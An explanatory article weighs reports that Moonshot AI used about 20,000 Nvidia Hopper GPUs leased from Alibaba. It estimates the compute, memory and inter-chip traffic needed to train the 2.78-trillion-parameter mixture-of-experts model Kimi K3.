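# What a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs implies about the training of Moonshot's Kimi K3

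## What was reported about the chips, and what is known about Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had done research at Google and Meta and taught at Tsinghua University before starting the company in early 2023. According to Sacra, which profiles private companies, Alibaba led a $1 billion investment in Moonshot in February 2024, and by October 2026 investors reportedly valued the company at about $50 billion. Alibaba owns part of Moonshot but also competes with it by training its own family of language models, called Qwen. Alibaba is best known for online shopping, but it also runs a large cloud business, which rents out computers in data centres.

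Companies train such models on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the GPUs used for AI, releases them in generations. The Hopper generation, introduced in 2022, includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20, which differ in speed, memory and how fast they pass data to one another. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and the GB300. US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, bar Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies.

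### The Bloomberg report

At the end of July 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot has a computing agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. Rooprai, relaying the story for Reuters, added that Alibaba expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud. Bloomberg's sources also said that Moonshot has access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia and is looking for more chips to train its next model. Two days earlier, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) had relayed a similar report about that search, according to which K4 would be significantly larger than K3. Reuters could not independently confirm Bloomberg's story, and neither Nvidia nor the US Commerce Department immediately answered its questions.

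All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the outlets that relayed it disagree on what the 20,000 chips did. Rooprai writes, more carefully, that the Alibaba cluster (a set of chips wired together so that they can share a job) provides a "key portion" of the computing power behind the Kimi models, in the plural. The Next Web states without qualification that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the cluster. Radio Seoul's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes Moonshot as training K3 on the chips in its headline, but its text describes the chips as supplying much of the computing capacity for the Kimi series.

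Moonshot sells access to its models, and every answer a customer receives takes GPU time. So do experiments with new designs, and so did the earlier Kimi models. A cluster could therefore provide a key portion of the power behind "the Kimi models" while being used much of the time to answer customers. Moonshot may also have other chips that Bloomberg's sources did not count, since a key portion is not the whole. Read carefully, the report means that Moonshot has the use of about 20,000 Hopper chips and that they make up a large part of its supply. It is not known whether K3's final training run (the run that produced the released model, as distinct from the experiments and failed runs before it) took place on those chips, or how many of them it used.

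The outlets also give different days for Bloomberg's report. Rooprai's story, dated Friday 31 July, says Bloomberg reported "on Friday", while The Next Web says Thursday. This is probably not a real disagreement, because an article published on Thursday evening in New York would reach readers in Asia on Friday morning.

### What Alibaba denied

The Next Web reports that several sources said the agreement was specifically for H200s, the most powerful chips of the Hopper generation. Rooprai's account does not include this detail. An Alibaba spokesperson told Reuters that the alleged supply of H200 chips to Moonshot was "completely groundless".

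Alibaba's denial is firm but narrow. It would be true if Alibaba had supplied Moonshot with 20,000 H100s, H800s or H20s, or with no chips at all. But according to The Next Web, Alibaba did not deny the 20,000-chip arrangement and declined to say which chips it involves. If there were no such arrangement, Alibaba could have said so. It is also unclear where the machines are, and a Chinese cloud company can lease capacity abroad and rent it to customers in China.

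Moonshot's own publications mention some of the chips it works with. *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), the post that launched the model, describes a test in which several models rewrote GPU kernels, the small programs that run directly on the chip, and names the Nvidia H200 as one of the chips used. A later version of the post replaces that name with "NVIDIA Hopper GPUs". It also mentions that Moonshot ran one of its benchmarks on H20s, where the official setting calls for H100s. These tests show that Moonshot's engineers were working with Hopper hardware in the summer of 2026, but they reveal very little about a cluster of 20,000 GPUs, because such tests need only a handful of chips.

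### Kimi K3 as Moonshot describes it

There is much less doubt about the model itself. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives 16 July as the launch date, though some news reports give 17 July. On 27 July Moonshot published a technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), and the model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download K3, run it and inspect how it is built.

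The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. K3 has 2.78 trillion of them, which Moonshot usually rounds to 2.8 trillion. The model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. Its context window, the most text it can take in at once, is about a million tokens. Each token passes through 93 layers of calculation, one after another.

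K3 is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only some of its 2.78 trillion parameters. In an ordinary model, every token goes through the same large network in each layer. In K3, 92 of the 93 layers each hold 896 smaller networks, called experts. A router scores all of them for each token and sends the token to the 16 with the highest scores. Codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that an expert is a small stack of number tables trained together with all the others from the start, not a separate model with its own speciality. Two further experts in each of these layers process every token.

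The parameters that a single token uses are called active parameters. K3 has 104.2 billion of them, just under 4 per cent of the total. The share is higher than 16 in 896 (about 2 per cent) because every token also passes through the parts of the model that the router does not control. The design is attractive to a company short of chips because the arithmetic per token grows with the active parameters, while the capacity to store what the model has learned grows with the total. K3 still has a large number of active parameters. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* compares it with V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active, less than half of K3's active count.

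The chips must hold all of K3's parameters in memory, including the inactive ones. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer by Tencent's technology desk on Wallstreetcn, puts one copy of the parameters at about 5.56 terabytes in a common training format that uses two bytes for each. That would fill about 70 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training needs several times as much memory, because the system must also store pending corrections to the parameters and many intermediate results. The explainer estimates that about a thousand chips would be enough to train a model of this size at all. K3's size therefore does not by itself require 20,000 chips, but the additional chips make training faster.

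Training has two main stages. In pre-training, usually the longest, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the training system adjusts it according to how well it did. Diogenes's *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the 47-page technical report, describes a pre-training run in four steps, which lengthened the texts from about 8,000 tokens to a million. Moonshot then used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialised versions of the model, and used these to guide the training of a single final model. The reinforcement learning was substantial. According to codepointer, Moonshot ran it inside 51 million sandboxes, small isolated virtual computers in which the model could try things out.

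K3 came close to the best American models of the time. At launch, Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the gap, but claimed that it beat every other model in the comparison. Outside testers broadly agreed. Codepointer reports that Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, gave K3 57.1 points, placing it fourth among 580 models. Fable 5 scored 59.9, GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9, and the next-best model with public weights, GLM-5.2, 51.1. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 also ranked first on Arena.ai for building web interfaces and second overall at Vals AI, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

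K3's standing varied by test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions, K3 answered 43.5 per cent correctly without tools, compared with 53.3 per cent for Fable 5. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35. But Moonshot notes that Fable 5 fell back on another model in 35 per cent of those tasks, which may have lowered its score.

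### What Moonshot has not published

Moonshot has described K3's design in detail but has said little about the resources used to make it. The Tencent writers note that Moonshot has not disclosed the number or type of chips used for the main pre-training run, the number of training tokens, or the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour).

Moonshot disclosed more about K3's predecessor, K2. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion as the number of pre-training tokens, and InfoQ (2025) describes the hardware as a cluster of H800s, which are Hopper GPUs, with eight in each machine.

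| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
| Context window | 128,000 tokens | about 1 million tokens |
| Tokens in pre-training | 15.5 trillion | undisclosed |
| Type of chip | H800 | undisclosed |

The two gaps at the bottom of the K3 column make the Bloomberg report hard to interpret. The natural measure of what a model took to make is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. This is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. In pre-training, the total depends mainly on how many parameters are active and how many tokens the model reads, since each token passes through each active parameter. Moonshot has published the number of active parameters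 but not the number of tokens. One could also estimate the compute from the GPU-hours and the type of chip, but those are missing too.

The Tencent writers suppose that Moonshot's resources resemble DeepSeek's, with thousands of Hopper-class chips but probably no large installation of Nvidia's Blackwell racks. Tencent is an investor in Moonshot, so its journalists might be better informed than most, but they present this as a guess and cite no source.

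### Three explanations

Moonshot says efficiency explains how it came so close to the leading American companies despite its restricted access to chips. It claims that K3's design, together with better data and training methods, improved scaling efficiency (how much a model improves for a given amount of training compute) by about 2.5 times over K2. If the claim is right, a Hopper cluster of the reported size may have been enough to train K3. Rooprai also reports that some Alibaba employees were disappointed that Kimi had overtaken their Qwen models although both teams had similar training resources, which fits Moonshot's explanation.

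The US government gives a different account of the hardware. It says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). If so, the 20,000 Hopper chips are only part of the hardware used to train K3, and an estimate of its training compute based on them alone will be too low.

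The remaining explanation is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, said in July that the government had information indicating that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5. The Next Web points out that he offered no evidence. If he is right, some of K3's ability came from a model that Anthropic had paid to train, and K3's own training compute understates what it took to reach that level.

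These explanations can all be true at once. Moonshot could have trained K3 efficiently on Hopper chips, rented Blackwell chips abroad for some of the work and trained on a rival's outputs. The more 20,000 Hopper chips could have done on their own, the less Moonshot would have needed foreign chips or American models.

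## How much 20,000 Hopper GPUs can compute, and how much Kimi K3 needed

Whether 20,000 Hopper GPUs could have trained K3 depends on how much arithmetic they can do in a few months and how much the training took. Nvidia's specifications largely determine the first amount, once one knows which Hopper chips the cluster contains. The second is harder to estimate without the number of training tokens, but K3's published design determines how much arithmetic each token takes, so one can calculate the total for any plausible token count.

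### What the cluster can supply

A cluster's total computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the utilisation (the share of that peak speed the run uses), and the length of the run.

Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Training usually uses BF16, which takes two bytes per number, and in BF16 an H100 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s for "dense" arithmetic. Nvidia often prints twice that figure in its brochures, but the higher figure applies only when half the entries in a table of parameters are zeros in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training doesn't meet that condition, so the dense figure is the right one to use.

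Twenty thousand H100s peak at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10¹⁹ is a 1 followed by 19 zeros). At 35 per cent utilisation, a rate taken from DeepSeek's training of its V3 model, they do about 6 × 10²³ FLOP a day, or 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

Other Hopper chips differ in ways that matter here. The last column of the table is calculated, and the rest are Nvidia's specifications. NVLink connects the GPUs inside one machine.

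| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s, dense BF16) | Memory | Memory speed | NVLink speed | 20,000 chips for 90 days at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| H800 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

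The H100, H800 and H200 do arithmetic equally fast. The H200 has more memory, so one copy of K3's parameters in BF16 fits on about 40 H200s instead of 70 H100s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that Nvidia cut the H800's NVLink speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with regulations. DeepSeek partly made up for the slower links by putting eight fast network cards in each machine, one for every GPU.

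The H20 has plenty of memory and fast links but only about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed. If Moonshot's 20,000 chips are H20s, the cluster can do less than a sixth of the work that 20,000 H100s could do in the same time. Whether they are H20s is the largest uncertainty about the hardware.

### Why chips run well below their peak

A GPU can do useful arithmetic only when it has the data it needs. In a mixture-of-experts model it often has to wait, because the experts for a given token may be on other chips. The system has to send the token's data to those chips and return the results. If the chips have no other work in the meantime, utilisation falls.

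Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, derive a formula for how this waiting compares with the work. The time spent sending data, divided by the time the experts spend calculating, is proportional to

chip speed ÷ (width of each expert × speed of the links).

A faster chip finishes its computation sooner, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting for data. For data sent over NVLink, the ratio of transfer time to computing time is 2.25 times as high on the H800 as on the H100, because the H800's links are slower. On the H20 the ratio is only about 15 per cent of the H100's, because the chip computes so slowly. An H20 cluster could therefore run at a higher utilisation than 35 per cent, which would offset some of its disadvantage.

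Engineers can avoid much of the waiting by giving the chip other work while data is in transit. DeepSeek did this with a schedule called DualPipe, which runs the calculations for some pieces of text while sending data for others. DeepSeek also avoided splitting individual layers across several GPUs during training, because doing so sends a lot of data over NVLink.

Uneven work also causes delays. If one chip holds the most heavily used experts, the others wait for it at every step. According to codepointer, Moonshot's software for K3 copies overloaded experts onto less busy chips, so that each chip handles exactly the same number of tokens. K3's Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw directly on the output of earlier ones, also add time. Chen and colleagues put this overhead at about 4 per cent when the layers are spread over many chips.

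Moonshot has not published K3's utilisation, and none of this gives a figure for it. The best substitute is the utilisation of similar models, and calculating that requires a way to count the arithmetic in a training run.

### How much arithmetic each token takes

Nearly all of a language model's computation is multiplying parameters by incoming numbers and adding the results to running totals. The model therefore performs two operations per active parameter when it processes a token and predicts the next one.

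Training then works backwards from the error in the prediction. For each parameter, the system calculates how the error would change if the parameter were slightly different, which takes another two operations. It also calculates how the error would change if the incoming number were slightly different, because the layer before needs this to make its own corrections. That takes two more. The total is six operations per active parameter per token:

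training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, so training it takes about 625 billion FLOP per token, or 6.25 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens. At 35 per cent utilisation, 20,000 H100s need a little over a day to train on a trillion tokens.

Before Moonshot published K3's weights, outside commentators had to guess its active parameter count, and some got it wrong. One guess was about 65 billion, and any estimate of K3's compute based on that figure is almost 40 per cent too low.

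The model dimensions that Moonshot AI lists suggest why the early guess was too low. Each layer has 896 selectable experts, and each expert consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. Each token uses 16 of these experts in each of 92 layers, which comes to 48.6 billion parameters. The two experts that process every token are twice as wide and add about 12 billion. The total is then 61 billion, close to the early guess. Most of the remaining 43 billion are in the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. By the same dimensions, all the selectable experts have 2.72 trillion parameters, which fits the published total of 2.78 trillion for the model.

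### What utilisation other companies achieved

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for readers to calculate its GPU utilisation in training. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the training run.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 H800 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens, or about 2.66 million for all of pre-training. At their BF16 peak, the chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and DeepSeek got about 35 per cent of that. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, gives the length of the run as 55 days on 2,048 H800s, which also comes to about 2.7 million GPU-hours.

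One reason to think Moonshot might have done worse is that the reported Alibaba cluster has about ten times as many chips as DeepSeek used. A larger cluster has more failures and has to move more data between machines.

The other is precision. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) notes that V3's training used FP8, a format with one byte per number. Hopper chips do FP8 arithmetic at twice the BF16 speed, so DeepSeek's 35 per cent would be only about 17 per cent measured against the FP8 peak. Moonshot AI describes training K3 with low-precision parameters only from the fine-tuning stage onward, after pre-training. If K3's pre-training used BF16 arithmetic, Moonshot had to keep its chips busy for much more of the time than DeepSeek did to reach the same 35 per cent.

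Another comparison is A.X K2, a mixture-of-experts model from South Korea's SK Telecom with 33 billion active parameters. It is unrelated to Kimi K2. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the company planned for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200s and pre-trained the model on about 8.2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that training. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in dense BF16, so the planned GPU time comes to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed, and the implied utilisation is about 23 per cent.

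That figure is less certain than DeepSeek's. The 70 days were a plan made before training, and if the run finished early, the true utilisation was higher. SK Telecom also chose a design that made training more stable but about 5 per cent slower. The B200 is faster than a Hopper GPU and harder to keep supplied with data. Still, the figure shows that a competent team can end up well below 35 per cent.

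A range of 20 to 45 per cent seems wide enough for K3. The low end is slightly below the A.X K2 figure. The high end would require Moonshot to beat DeepSeek's effective rate by more than a quarter, on a cluster up to ten times as large.

### How long K3's pre-training would have taken

The number of training tokens is the largest unknown. K2's 15.5 trillion is a reasonable low estimate, since Moonshot already had that text and had little reason to train a larger model on less.

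The upper case uses K2's ratio of training tokens to active parameters. *Kimi K2* gives a more exact figure of 32.6 billion active parameters, which makes K2's ratio about 475. The ratio was 400 for V3 and about 250 for A.X K2. At K2's ratio, K3 would have needed about 50 trillion tokens. Thirty trillion lies between the two cases and gives a ratio of 288, a little above that of A.X K2. These are assumptions about K3, and Moonshot has confirmed none of them.

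The days in the table are for pre-training alone, with all 20,000 chips working on it.

| Assumed tokens | Training compute | H100, H800 or H200 at 20% | The same at 35% | The same at 45% | H20 at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 days | 16 days | 13 days | 108 days |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 55 days | 31 days | 24 days | 210 days |
| 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 91 days | 52 days | 41 days | 349 days |

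On the faster chips, even the largest run at the lowest utilisation takes about three months. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K3 a year later, so it had time for a run of that length.

Moonshot would not have needed the whole cluster either. At 35 per cent utilisation, about 7,000 H100s could have processed 30 trillion tokens in 90 days, leaving 13,000 for customers and experiments. Processing 15.5 trillion tokens in the same time would have required 3,600 H100s, and 50 trillion about 11,600. But a cluster the size of DeepSeek's, with 2,048 H800s, would have taken about ten months to process 30 trillion.

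Training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than V3, and the reported cluster could do that in about five days. K3 took at least three times as much compute as K2 if Moonshot trained it on the same number of tokens, about six times as much with 30 trillion tokens, and ten times as much with 50 trillion.

It is unclear whether Moonshot could have found 50 trillion tokens worth training on. SK Telecom started with about 16.2 trillion candidate tokens and used only about half, because it lacked the compute and time for the rest. Moonshot wrote in 2025 that high-quality human text was becoming scarce, and for K2 it used a language model to rewrite some of its documents in different styles. In one experiment, an early version of K2 trained once on each of ten rewritten versions of a set of texts correctly answered 28.9 per cent of the questions on SimpleQA, a test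 of factual knowledge, compared with 23.8 per cent for a version trained ten times on the originals.

Rewriting can therefore stretch a limited supply of text, though Moonshot rewrote each of K2's large collections at most twice. K3 was also trained on images and video, which are converted into tokens too. So 50 trillion tokens is possible, but the middle case seems more likely because 50 trillion would have required a lot of repetition, rewriting or visual material.

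### What the formula leaves out

#### Long inputs

The formula includes the computation done with the model's parameters but omits the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

K3 has two kinds of attention layer. In 69 of the 93 layers, the model keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work per token stays the same however long the text is. If we apply Chen and colleagues' count of the operations to K3's dimensions, these layers add less than half a per cent to the formula's total. In the other 24 layers, the model compares each token with every earlier one.

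That comparison takes little compute for short texts but a great deal for long ones. It adds 2 to 3 per cent to the formula's figure at 8,000 tokens, the length at which Moonshot began pre-training, and about 20 per cent at 64,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the length at which pre-training ended, it adds three to four times the formula's figure, if the texts really are that long.

The increase in compute depends on how much of the training used very long texts. If 1 per cent of the tokens came from texts of a million tokens, total compute would rise by 3 or 4 per cent. If 5 per cent did, it would rise by 15 to 19 per cent. An increase of more than 20 per cent would be surprising, because very long documents are rare and companies usually keep the long-text stages of training brief, partly because they take more compute.

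#### Images and synthetic text

Encoding images adds much less compute. K3 turns them into tokens with a separate network of 401 million parameters, under half a per cent of the active parameter count. Even if that network processes several image patches for each token it produces, it adds 1 or 2 per cent to the compute for the visual tokens. The formula already counts the main model's work on those tokens, as long as the token count includes them.

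Having a model rewrite text also takes compute. Writing a token takes only two operations per active parameter, because the model does not have to calculate corrections to its parameters as it does in training. If a model the size of K2 had written 10 trillion tokens for K3, it would have used about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3 to 4 per cent of the middle case. The share of chip time would be larger, because writing uses chips less efficiently than training does.

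#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could change the result more than anything else on this list. For each token, the model takes two operations per active parameter to write an attempt at a task, and another six to learn from it. In the last stage of K3's training, a specialised version of the model also scored each token the final model wrote, which adds two more.

DeepSeek's full training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Less than 5 per cent of that went to everything after the main pre-training run, including extending the model to longer texts. Moonshot did far more training at this later stage for K3, using 51 million sandboxes.

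Moonshot has not said how much text the model wrote in the sandboxes. If each sandbox held one attempt of 50,000 tokens, writing the attempts and learning from them would have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 11 per cent of the middle case for pre-training. With attempts of 200,000 tokens, the share would be 45 per cent. The number of attempts could be lower than the number of sandboxes, since Moonshot copied some sandboxes for grading and used others to test the finished model. It could also be higher, since tasks such as mathematics problems may not have needed a sandbox.

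Reinforcement learning takes more chip time than these shares suggest. A model writes one token at a time, and for each step the chip must fetch parameters from memory, often to do only a little arithmetic with them, so utilisation is much lower than in pre-training. If utilisation was 5 per cent while the model was writing and 35 per cent while it was learning, the shorter attempts would have occupied the whole cluster for about 9 days and the longer ones for about 36. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taken as long as pre-training.

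Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread out than pre-training. Codepointer reports that Moonshot could run a reinforcement learning experiment with million-token inputs on a few hundred GPUs. Work like this can fit into whatever part of a cluster is free, or run on separate chips elsewhere. The H20 is much better suited to the text generation it involves than to pre-training, because generation depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic.

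Good utilisation at this size takes considerable engineering. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* how their company, Applied Compute, had to redesign parts of its system to train K3 further, because the model's size put so much strain on its training software, network and storage. Moonshot had the advantage of designing the model and training system together.

#### Failures and restarts

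When a chip fails during a large run, the system usually goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work since then. The prediction error can also jump suddenly and force engineers to go back further. *Kimi K2* reports no such jumps over 15.5 trillion tokens, but Moonshot changed a lot between K2 and K3, so K3's run may have been less smooth. If the run lost a tenth of its time, the middle case would take 35 days instead of 31.

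A restart from the beginning would use much more compute, but it would count as a failed run, not part of the final one. Failed runs and experiments can together use far more compute than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024.

### Putting the pessimistic assumptions together

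If all these corrections lengthened the final run, it would have taken about 165 days, or five and a half months, on 20,000 H100s, H800s or H200s. This estimate assumes 50 trillion tokens at 20 per cent utilisation, an extra 20 per cent for long inputs, a tenth of the time wasted by failures, and reinforcement learning with the longer attempts. With the most favourable assumptions, the run would have taken about three weeks.

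Even in the pessimistic case, training would have fit into the year between K2 and K3, although the cluster could have done little else during the run. In the middle case, pre-training and reinforcement learning together would have taken 40 to 70 days. If the chips are H100s, H800s or H200s, there were enough of them to train K3.

Training K3 would have been much harder on H20s. In the middle case, pre-training alone takes 210 days at 35 per cent utilisation. Because the H20's links are fast relative to its arithmetic, Moonshot might have managed 60 per cent, cutting this to about 120 days. At that rate, 15.5 trillion tokens would take about two months, but 50 trillion would take almost seven months on every chip in the cluster, while Moonshot also had customers to serve.

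## The case that efficient training on Hopper chips was enough

Moonshot says it learned to get more out of its chips because, in the words of its president, Yutong Zhang, it could not "simply scale up compute". Outside analysts accept part of this account. Chen and colleagues, who include Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, credit K3's performance to its unconventional techniques. But that is a judgement about the model's design, and it could be right even if K3 was not trained entirely on Hopper chips.

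Twenty thousand H100s, H800s or H200s could have done the arithmetic of K3's pre-training in weeks. But training can still fail if the model does not fit in the cluster's memory or if the chips sit idle waiting for data from one another. K3 makes both problems worse because it has 2.78 trillion parameters and 896 experts in each layer.

### Fitting the model into memory

Besides K3's 5.56 terabytes of parameters, the training system has to store the gradients, which are the corrections it calculates for each parameter. It also needs a more precise copy of the parameters, because many corrections are too small to register in BF16. Finally, it needs a running average of past gradients to smooth out the corrections. The sizes below are typical, and Moonshot's published software uses the first two.

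| Stored during training | Bytes per parameter | Total for K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in BF16 | 2 | 5.6 TB |
| Gradients | 4 | 11.1 TB |
| Precise copy of the parameters | 4 | 11.1 TB |
| Running average of past gradients | 4 | 11.1 TB |
| All of these | 14 | 38.9 TB |

This data would fill the memory of about 490 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or about 280 H200s. Adam, the most common training method, would need 50 terabytes because it keeps a second running average for each parameter. K3 uses a variant of Muon, a newer method that keeps only one running average for most parameters.

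A cluster of 20,000 H100s has 1,600 terabytes of memory, which is enough in total, but the model has to be divided among the chips without overfilling any of them. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot did this for K2 on H800s. Moonshot split the layers into 16 stages and spread the experts of each stage over 16 GPUs, so one copy of K2 occupied 256 GPUs. It ran several copies at the same time on different text and divided the precise parameters and running averages among them.

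In that arrangement, each GPU held about 23 gigabytes of K2's parameters and gradients. K3's would take 65 gigabytes, which would leave only 15 on an 80-gigabyte chip for everything else, including the intermediate results of the calculation.

Moonshot changed the arrangement for K3. Tim Rots, who rebuilt K3's design at small scale from the technical report, lists the main changes. Moonshot also divides the gradients among the copies of the model and keeps them in host memory, the ordinary memory of the machine that houses the GPUs. It stores intermediate results in FP8, which halves their size. With the gradients moved out of GPU memory, K3's parameters take about 22 gigabytes on each of 256 GPUs, slightly less than K2's parameters and gradients took together.

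Moving data to host memory and back takes time, but companies with newer chips do it too. Applied Compute trains on B300s, Blackwell chips with about 270 gigabytes of memory each, and still keeps some of the Adam optimizer's data, such as its running averages, in host memory.

### Traffic between chips

K3 sends each token to 16 experts per layer, twice as many as K2, but it sends each expert half as many numbers. A table of parameters reduces the token's 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before they leave the chip, and another restores the full length after the experts' results come back. Each token therefore causes the same traffic between chips per layer as in K2, about 115 kilobytes in each direction.

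Chen and colleagues think this is probably why Moonshot chose these sizes. But they consider the ratio of sending time to computing time more important, and that ratio is a third lower in K3 than in K2. Each K3 expert has an inner width of 3,072, compared with 2,048 in K2, so it does 50% more arithmetic for the same traffic. Moonshot had already trained K2 on H800s, which have the slowest links of any Hopper chip considered here, and K3's experts would be easier to keep busy on the same hardware.

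MoonEP, the library Moonshot wrote to move tokens between experts, reduces the traffic further. When several of a token's experts are on the same GPU, MoonEP sends one copy of the token and the receiving GPU duplicates it. If the experts are spread evenly over eight GPUs, 16 experts chosen at random will be on about seven of them, so MoonEP sends about seven copies instead of 16. DeepSeek's library, DeepEP, sends more copies but shrinks each one to FP8, according to Codepointer.

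The number of GPUs that fast links can connect is a more serious limit. NVLink normally joins eight Hopper GPUs in one machine, and traffic between machines uses a slower network. In its launch post, Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on groups of at least 64 closely linked chips, and the wording implies that large groups also help training. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks that link 72. Hopper owners have to work around the eight-GPU limit, and their success depends partly on how evenly the model spreads work across its experts.

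### Keeping the experts equally busy

Suppose K3 trains on a batch of 56,000 tokens. The router sends each token to 16 of the 896 experts, so an even split would give each expert 1,000 tokens. Without load balancing, the router would send far more to a few experts. Those experts would learn faster and receive still more tokens, while others would get none and stop improving.

To balance the load across experts in V3, DeepSeek added a correction to each expert's score and raised or lowered it by a fixed step after every batch. The step is the same size whether an expert received 1,100 tokens or 10,000. With nearly 900 experts, a large step overshoots and a small one takes too long.

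Moonshot's method, Quantile Balancing, calculates the correction directly. For each token, the system finds the 17th-highest score, which an expert has to beat to be among the 16. Subtracting this from an expert's score gives that expert's margin for the token. The system then finds the correction that would leave exactly 1,000 of that expert's 56,000 margins above zero, and applies it to the next batch. At full scale, collecting every margin would create a lot of traffic between GPUs, so each GPU only counts how many margins fall into each of a few hundred ranges and shares the counts.

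Because each correction is based on the previous batch, the next batch can still be uneven. MoonEP evens out the remaining load by copying overloaded experts to less busy GPUs. It puts the copies in spare slots before the experts run, and afterwards returns their gradients to the GPU that normally holds the expert. Since every GPU ends up with the same number of tokens, Moonshot can reserve exactly the memory it needs for them. DeepEP has to reserve enough for the worst case, in which every token goes to one GPU, and with eight GPUs that takes eight times as much memory.

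The documentation for Moonshot AI's *MoonEP* compares it with DeepEP on eight H20s. As the load becomes more uneven, training with DeepEP slows down and eventually runs out of memory, while training with MoonEP keeps its speed. Moonshot ran this comparison itself, and a test on eight GPUs doesn't show whether the result holds on thousands. Rots tested the balancing rule on 200 deliberately lopsided cases, and it worked in all of them. This is evidence that the method works, but not that it is fast, because Rots's version doesn't send tokens between GPUs.

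During training, each GPU needs as many spare slots as it has experts of its own. With K3's experts spread over eight GPUs, that means 112 slots per GPU, which take about 22 gigabytes of memory for parameters and gradients.

K3 could have trained on ordinary eight-GPU Hopper machines. If Moonshot had cut the 93 layers into 31 stages of three, with one machine for each stage, a copy of the model would have occupied 248 GPUs. Each GPU would have held about 22 gigabytes of parameters, another 22 for the spare slots, and a few for its share of the precise parameters and running averages. That would have left about 30 of an H100's 80 gigabytes for intermediate results and for gradients on their way to host memory. All expert traffic would have stayed on NVLink. But a long chain of stages has more idle time, because the later stages wait for the first text to reach them.

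### Long texts

Sixty-nine of K3's layers keep a running summary of the text, using a method called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). In each of these layers, the summary consists of 96 tables of 128 by 128 numbers, one for each attention head (a part of the layer that tracks its own kind of relation between tokens).

For every new token, a head first fades the 128 rows of its table to make room. Each row fades at its own rate, which depends on the token, so one row can keep its contents for a whole document while another loses them within a few words. The head then looks up what the table contains under the new token's key, a list of 128 numbers that works like an address, removes some or all of it, and writes the new content there.

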